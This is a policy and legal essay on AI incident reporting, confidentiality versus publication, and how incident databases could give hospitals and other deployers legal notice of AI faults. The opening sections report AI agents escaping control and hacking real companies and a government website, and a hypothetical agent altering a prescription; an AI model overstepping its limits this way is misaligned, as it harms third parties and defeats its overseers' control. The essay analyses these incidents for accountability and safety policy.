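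Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in California's definition. The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer, would have required evidence of deception and of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the standard in California, New York or Illinois, whose similar law takes effect in 2027.

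It is less clear whether the breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act. Fischer and Presta doubt that it fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it did not lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents might not be. The AI Office evidently thought it had some authority, because it judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

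The public learned of the breach from OpenAI, not through any of these regimes. OpenAI also published a technical report and let the research organisation METR investigate. A Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. So the Commission knew about the hazard before other companies using similar agents did. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that other recent cases also came to light outside these regimes, through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached.

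Voluntary disclosure is less reliable than OpenAI's announcement might suggest. After one of its agents breached an Australian government website containing health insurance statistics, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A business that connected a Gemini agent to its network during that time could not have learned of the attacks from a public source.

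The breach has increased pressure for stricter rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that leaving such incidents out of the law was a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

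### What a confidential report tells other deployers

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which formally notifies a government body, from information sharing, in which developers, researchers, governments and civil society learn from one another. The new laws mostly provide for incident reporting, but a deployer gets notice only from information sharing.

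Suppose in March 2027 an AI agent at one hospital goes beyond its instructions, changes a patient's prescription and injures her. The developer reports this to New York within 72 hours. In June, the same agent does the same thing at a second hospital. The developer had actual notice by March, and its report is evidence of the date. The state office also knew. But the second hospital had no notice if it had heard nothing from the developer, the office or the press, because it could not have found the report by searching.

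The second patient would therefore have a much stronger claim against the developer than against the hospital. The RAISE Act does not let her sue over a failure to report, but it preserves her rights under other laws, including negligence law. The Arizona ruling in *Conklin* suggests that filing the report would not satisfy the developer's duty to warn its customers.

Secrecy could even help the second hospital in court. The hospital could argue that if the state office knew about the problem and saw no need to issue an alert, a hospital that knew less could hardly have been careless. The argument is reasonable, but it means a law intended to make AI safer could weaken the patient's case against the hospital.

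A yearly summary would change this only slightly. If New York reported in 2028 that two agents had changed prescriptions without permission, hospitals would know this kind of harm was possible, and they should then restrict what their agents can do. They still would not know whether the product they use was involved, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

Hospitals can get around part of this problem by asking their suppliers about incidents. The public records exemptions limit what people can obtain from the state, and neither state's reporting rules forbid a developer from telling its customers about an incident. A large hospital could require its supplier by contract to pass on any report that concerns the model it uses. If such terms become common, a court might ask why a hospital that gives an agent access to prescriptions did not include them in its contract.

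### Confidentiality or publication

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that a detailed account of how an agent got past its controls could help someone repeat the attack before other companies have fixed the same weakness. Reports may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company monitors its models. Promising confidentiality may make developers more candid, although nobody has measured the effect on AI companies. Early reports are likely to contain mistakes. If New York published every 72-hour report, a hospital might switch off a useful tool because of a suspicion that the developer disproved a week later.

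However, a warning prevents accidents only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The EU unit that enforces the rules for the largest models had 36 people when it gained its powers, according to The Next Web, and it cannot check how every deployer in Europe uses each model. Publication also lets outsiders notice what a regulator has missed, which surgeons could not do while the FDA kept its stapler reports hidden.

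The security argument applies mainly to the details of an attack, and it gets weaker once the developer has fixed the problem. A hospital needs to know the product's name and version, what went wrong and what to do until there is a fix, but not how an agent got around its controls. An authority could usually publish that much while keeping the full report confidential. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a version number, and the crash reports show how much less useful an entry is without one.

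New York could start publishing such alerts without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the state office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident. Alerts about those incidents would still leave out the added dose, which probably does not count as a critical safety incident.

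## Rules for turning reports into duties, and the databases they need

Even if a state office published an alert about the hospital's note-taking tool, a court would have to decide what the hospital should have done in response. Courts could treat every public report as notice, require an official finding first, or let a deployer's duties grow with the strength of the reports. Each rule needs a different kind of database.

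### Every public report gives notice

Under the strictest rule, a hospital would have constructive notice of any report about its AI tool from the day the report went online, whether or not anyone there read it. California treats recorded land transfers this way, and the EU comes close to it for manufacturers, who must take into account all accessible knowledge. Nobody seems to have proposed this rule for AI deployers, so the version here is an extension of those two.

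Its main attraction is certainty, because both sides would know the date when notice began and the patient would not have to prove who read what. Unlike a Georgia landowner now, a hospital could not gain by avoiding the records. Searching would also take less effort if automatic matching became reliable.

Abungu (2026) argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability, so developers should not escape liability by claiming that the exact path to an injury was obscure. This rule is easier to justify for developers than for deployers such as hospitals, which did not make those choices.

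The rule goes too far because it gives an anonymous complaint the same effect as a supplier's admission. It also contradicts *Crawford*, where one article in *The Lancet* was not enough. And it would give deployers far too many reports to act on. Computer security had the same problem with software flaws. The US national list held more than 160,000 flaws when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance in *BOD 22-01*, and attackers were known to have used fewer than 4% of them. An organisation that treated every listed flaw as urgent would have spent nearly all its time on flaws nobody was exploiting.

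Patients also have little need for the rule when a hazard is as well known as hallucination. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, claimants can increasingly cite hallucination as evidence of foreseeability.

### Only an official finding gives notice

The opposite rule would count only a regulator's finding or alert as notice. An official alert has a date, specifies who should act, and comes from someone who has checked the facts. A two-doctor clinic could comply by reading the alerts it receives by post. Mr Justice Mustill took a similar approach when he dated the shipyards' negligence from a government pamphlet, although he did not say that only a government could give notice.

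But officials can be very slow, as they were with morcellators and many of the drugs they eventually withdrew. For AI, there may be no official who can see the pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. None of the reporting duties it found requires anyone to combine reports about different developers. If ten hospitals using four suppliers' tools all report added doses, each supplier's file may look unremarkable.

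The rule would also let a hospital read all ten reports and do nothing until a regulator wrote to it. That can't be right, because the hospital would already have actual notice. An official alert should always count as notice, but the lack of one should not be an excuse.

### CISA's list of exploited flaws

CISA has applied a version of the official-finding rule since 2021. Its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is a free public list of software flaws that attackers have used. Civilian federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline, and anyone else can use the list.

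CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw. The flaw must have a standard identifier, reliable evidence must show that someone has used it or tried to use it against a system without permission, and there must be a clear way to fix it. A researcher's demonstration does not count as evidence. CISA talks to the companies and researchers who report attacks and traces news stories back to their sources. If it still has doubts, it leaves the flaw off the list but keeps a note in case better evidence turns up. Each entry gives the identifier, vendor, product, description, required action and due date, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025).

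The original deadline was two weeks for most flaws. An agency that could not fix one in time had to take the affected system off its network. In June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a replacement that sets the deadline by four questions, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists:

- Can people outside the agency reach the system?
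- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

If the answers are the worst possible, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. A low-risk flaw can sometimes wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026). Agencies must meet the new deadlines in every case from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting short ones. In late October it gave agencies only days to patch critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026).

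The evidence on whether lists like this get flaws fixed is mixed. SecurityWeek notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline under the first directive. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws generally, found that organisations were disclosing them faster but still took a median of 1,668 days to fix them. Regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications were quicker, and the study presumes that regulation was the reason. This fits what happened with invented citations and drug warnings, where publicity alone did not reliably change behaviour.

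Deadlines written for federal agencies may affect what courts expect of other organisations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States because courts ask what practice is reasonable. The law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the new deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation has to follow. A court could reasonably treat a listing as notice to a private company without holding the company to the three-day deadline.

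An AI version of the catalogue would need a different third condition. A patch usually fixes a software flaw, but AI failures are probabilistic and hard to remove from a model, as Wei and Heim point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. If every entry needed a fix from the developer, the catalogue would leave out most failures deployers need to know about. The catalogue should accept a precaution the deployer can take, such as turning off automatic dose entry.

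One good list might serve many countries. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) examined 1,632 records in the EU's feed of exploited flaws and found that all but four came from CISA's catalogue. But everyone who relies on that catalogue also shares its omissions.

### Duties that rise in steps

A third rule would match the duty to the strength of the evidence. For the hospital's note-taking tool, it might work like this:

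| Duty | What triggers it | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Inquire | One credible report of serious harm involving the same product, or a similar tool doing the same job | Asks the supplier about the fault, checks which version it runs, and asks its own staff |
| Monitor | Several independent reports, one report with firm evidence, or an evasive answer from the supplier | Compares a sample of signed notes with the recordings |
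| Add safeguards | An official finding or the hospital's own checks suggest that a precaution would cost less than the harm it prevents | Makes the software hold back each dose until a doctor confirms it |
| Suspend use | A confirmed fault could kill or seriously injure someone, and no safeguard controls it well enough | Turns off the feature, or the whole tool |

This ladder is a synthesis of existing law, and no court has adopted it for AI. The triggers resemble the factors in *Timberwalk*. The duty to inquire comes from cases and statutes on suspicious circumstances, and the duty to add safeguards comes from Hand's comparison of costs. The EU's AI Act will impose a partial version of the ladder on deployers of high-risk systems. CISA's four questions are the closest thing to a step rule already in operation.

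A hospital would not always start with the least demanding duty. If the supplier wrote to say that its tool had added fatal doses at three hospitals, the hospital should turn off dose entry that afternoon. A precaution that costs almost nothing, like the dye in *Roe*, might be required after the first credible report.

The rule usefully gives a weak report some effect without giving it too much, but it is vague. Texas judges disagreed about whether the same ten robberies made a murder foreseeable, and a hospital manager with ten incident reports would find it just as hard to decide whether they made harm foreseeable. CISA avoids much of this vagueness by asking set questions and fixing deadlines according to the answers. A health regulator or professional body could do the same for AI tools, for instance by giving hospitals a week to contact the supplier after a report of a serious injury.

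Fixed questions can become a formality, though. Mascellino quotes Denis Calderone, a security executive, asking who will make sure that agencies assess their risks properly instead of ticking a box. A hospital could likewise send its supplier a form letter, file the reply and treat that as its inquiry.

### What ten reports can justify

An example with invented figures helps show why inquiry should be separate from remedy. Suppose ten public reports describe the tool adding a dose that a doctor then failed to notice. Nobody knows what share of these events is publicly reported, or exactly how often people have used the tool.

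| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events reported | 50% | 5% |
| Events that really happened | 20 | 200 |
| Uses of the tool | 20 million | 2 million |
| Events per use | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Events a year at a hospital with 500,000 uses | 0.5 | 50 |
| Yearly loss at $20,000 per event | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Yearly saving from a safeguard that halves the harm | $5,000 | $500,000 |

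If the safeguard costs $100,000 a year, adopting it would cost the hospital a net $95,000 at the lowest rate and save it a net $400,000 at the highest. The ten reports are consistent with both rates, so they do not show whether the Hand formula requires the safeguard.

Now suppose that a $10,000 audit would reveal which of the two extremes is true. If the hospital would otherwise do nothing, the audit is worth its cost when

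p × ($500,000 − $100,000) > $10,000

where p is the probability that the high rate is the true one. The audit therefore pays if p is above 2.5%. (If p is above about 89%, the hospital should skip the audit and buy the safeguard.) Ten reports of the same dangerous error would usually be enough to make the high rate at least that plausible, so the hospital should investigate even though it may not yet owe patients the safeguard.

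For the audit, the hospital could compare 30,000 signed notes with their recordings. At the high rate, it should expect to find three bad doses and would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. At the low rate, it would almost certainly find none. The budget is 33 cents a note, so software would have to compare the notes and leave only the suspicious ones for a person to check.

Better public data might make the audit unnecessary. If the supplier disclosed that customers had used the tool 20 million times, the highest possible rate would fall to 1 in 100,000 and the safeguard would save at most $50,000. The hospital could then reasonably decide against the safeguard without checking any notes. If the true figure were 2 million uses, the safeguard would save between $50,000 and $500,000, and the audit would still be worth considering.

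A patient who proved that the hospital ignored all ten reports could still lose on causation. A safeguard that halves the harm has an even chance of stopping any particular error, which falls just short of the "more likely than not" standard. She would need evidence that the safeguard catches the kind of error that harmed her.

### Small clinics, new versions and floods of reports

A clinic with 5,000 uses a year has a hundredth of the hospital's exposure. Even at the high rate, the safeguard would save it only $5,000 a year, so it should neither buy the safeguard nor pay for its own audit. It should still ask the supplier about the reports. Clinics could share the cost of an audit, as with database searches, and a hundred of them would pay $100 each. The step rule works tolerably for small deployers if a supplier or professional body organises the sharing, but otherwise a clinic's patients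 get less protection than a hospital's.

Updates are harder to handle. Suppose the supplier replaced the underlying model in June and all ten reports date from the spring. Ignoring those reports would let a supplier erase its record every few months by releasing a new version, but counting them in full would be unfair if the new model no longer makes the mistake. A sensible compromise is to let old reports trigger an inquiry but not a costly safeguard. The supplier can run the recordings behind the earlier errors through the new version, and if it says it has not tried this, the hospital should move up to monitoring. CISA keeps old flaws in its catalogue because it does not assume that everyone has installed the fix. It removes an entry only if the vendor's update does more harm than the flaw, and restores the entry once the vendor has fixed the update.

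A rule that only counted reports would fail if it were flooded with trivial ones. Fifty complaints about misspelt street names are not a warning about drug doses, and a competitor could generate fifty more in a minute. The step rule should count only independent reports supported by some evidence. But a trivial error can have the same cause as a serious one. If the tool turns "Forty" into "Fourteen" in an address, it may do the same to a dose, so whoever runs the database should check how the error arose before dismissing it.

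Hindsight is another problem, which Lord Justice Denning tried to avoid in *Roe*. The newsletter fathomai expresses sympathy for a future juror who has to judge which safety tests an AI company should have chosen ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. It adds that the verdict may come too late to teach companies anything about current practice. The step rule reduces the hindsight problem because jurors start with a modest question. They can decide fairly easily whether a hospital that received a serious report called its supplier. Hindsight is much more likely to distort their view of whether the hospital should have bought a particular safeguard. A short note written at the time, explaining what the hospital knew and why it decided as it did, would help.

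### Errors that users cannot foresee

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, raises the most serious objection to relying on negligence law. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot, so a doctor using one often cannot tell a mistake from a correct but surprising result. No theory of negligence blames people for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care, so Selbst expects that injured patients will regularly lose their cases. No one will be at fault for the injuries that still occur, though the tool may reduce the total number.

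Selbst also doubts that the law will catch up with AI through experience, as it usually does with new technology. AI companies are secretive, the tools change quickly, and their behaviour depends on where people use them. Incident records should help by letting a hospital learn from others' experience, but only if they describe the tool's version and setting well enough for the hospital to compare them with its own.

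The objection is weak for the note-taking tool, because the doctor was in the room and can see that nobody prescribed the dose. It is even weaker for invented citations, since *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes fabrication as a foreseeable engineering risk that can follow from how a system is built and what people put into it.

The case against relying on human vigilance is especially strong when a tool reads scans and reports a low risk of cancer based on features no radiologist recognises. Public reports that the tool sometimes misses tumours would not help the radiologist spot which of today's results is wrong, so telling the radiologist to be more careful would achieve little. The hospital could instead compare the tool's results with later diagnoses, or arrange a second reading for patients with symptoms. Harvard's JOLT Digest warns that requiring oversight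 people cannot reliably perform sets them up to fail and makes them absorb the blame for a defective system. The step rule should therefore avoid safeguards that consist only of a person watching more carefully.

If the hospital does all this and finds that the tool still detects more tumours than radiologists do alone, keeping it is reasonable. A patient whose tumour it missed has no negligence claim against the hospital, however many reports there were, so Selbst is right about her case. The step rule can require a hospital to investigate, but it doesn't provide compensation for errors that remain after reasonable care.

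Her better claim may be against the developer. Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a claimant should be able to reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safe performance. That would help a patient if the tool did something no working product should do, but it may not help if the miss was within the developer's advertised error rate. Selbst's own minimum remedy is legislation requiring AI to be transparent and interpretable.

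### What the database should record

The strict rule needs only a searchable archive with reliable dates. The official-finding rule needs an authority with the staff to check reports and publish conclusions. The step rule needs more than either, because deployers have to judge how similar, serious and reliable the reports are.

| Feature | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Product, version and settings | To tell whether an earlier failure could happen on the deployer's own system |
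| Number of uses | To turn a count of failures into a rough rate |
| Type of failure | To connect reports about different products that share the same danger |
| Dated alerts | To show when a deployer could have known |
| Visible corrections | To show what the entry looked like before someone changed it |
| Protection for reporters | To encourage hospitals and developers to supply the rest |

Usage figures would probably make the biggest difference, as the example with 20 million uses shows. Drug regulators get these figures through Sentinel, but for AI, usually only developers have them. Developers could report them every three months, in broad bands if exact figures are commercially sensitive. Databases could collect version and settings by asking everyone who files a report for the same facts. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a standard set of contents for compulsory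 reports that voluntary and public reports could also follow. Any such form could usefully be checked against the eight facts in the Tesla case.

Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI use leads to harm, which are a starting point for grouping failures. These categories are too broad for a hospital looking for reports of added doses, so each would need finer divisions.

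Dates are easy to get wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to measure how long attackers had used software flaws before a fix appeared. One of their data collectors had mistaken the publication of attack code for an actual attack, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. One catalogue had given 11% of its listings the date on which the flaw became public. They corrected these errors because they could trace each date to its source. In a lawsuit, a similar mistake could make a hospital seem to have ignored a warning for months before anyone issued it. The database should therefore record separately when the event happened, when someone reported it, when the entry appeared and when it last changed.

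### Wei and Heim's design choices and GovAI's reforms

The two most developed sets of design proposals for AI reporting have different aims. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries and explain when each design makes sense. They identify seven design choices: the purpose of the system, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. GovAI recommends seven specific changes to the state and EU rules on the most advanced models.

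Wei and Heim agree with GovAI that near misses are valuable, but they differ on how to collect them. GovAI wants to make reporting compulsory. Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and that safety researchers agree these systems should not punish people who report themselves. They cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a database limited to injuries would exclude most of the early warnings. A compulsory system would need to define a near miss carefully. When US rules on disclosing defects were unclear, carmakers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for the same problem.

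GovAI wants developers to preserve specified data, make it possible to tell reliably which AI agent did what, and accept independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses. These measures would produce better evidence and help fill in the version, settings and cause that public entries often lack. GovAI also wants someone to check that developers fix the failures. Most of its proposals concern advanced models, including during training and testing, so they might not cover the added dose. Wei and Heim propose broader reporting, with separate channels for users, employees, companies and the public. A nurse or pharmacist could then report the dose even if the developer never heard of it.

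Wei and Heim also cite some of the best available evidence that compulsory reporting can reduce harm. A 2023 study found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. The companies may have taken more care because an enforcer was watching. That is an argument for accountability, which Wei and Heim think a single system can seldom combine well with learning.

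GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be needed. Separation would work well for the step rule. A body without power to punish could collect detailed reports in confidence and publish dated alerts that name the product, version and failure. Courts could treat an alert as notice to the deployers who receive it, while the law prevented the original report from being used against the organisation that filed it. A regulator would run the compulsory system for deaths and serious injuries.

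Getting companies to join the voluntary half could be difficult. The US railway regulator copied the aviation scheme, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI developers compete more fiercely over technical secrets than airlines do, and their staff rarely have unions to help run such a scheme. Hospitals could apply some pressure by refusing to buy an AI tool unless its supplier takes part.
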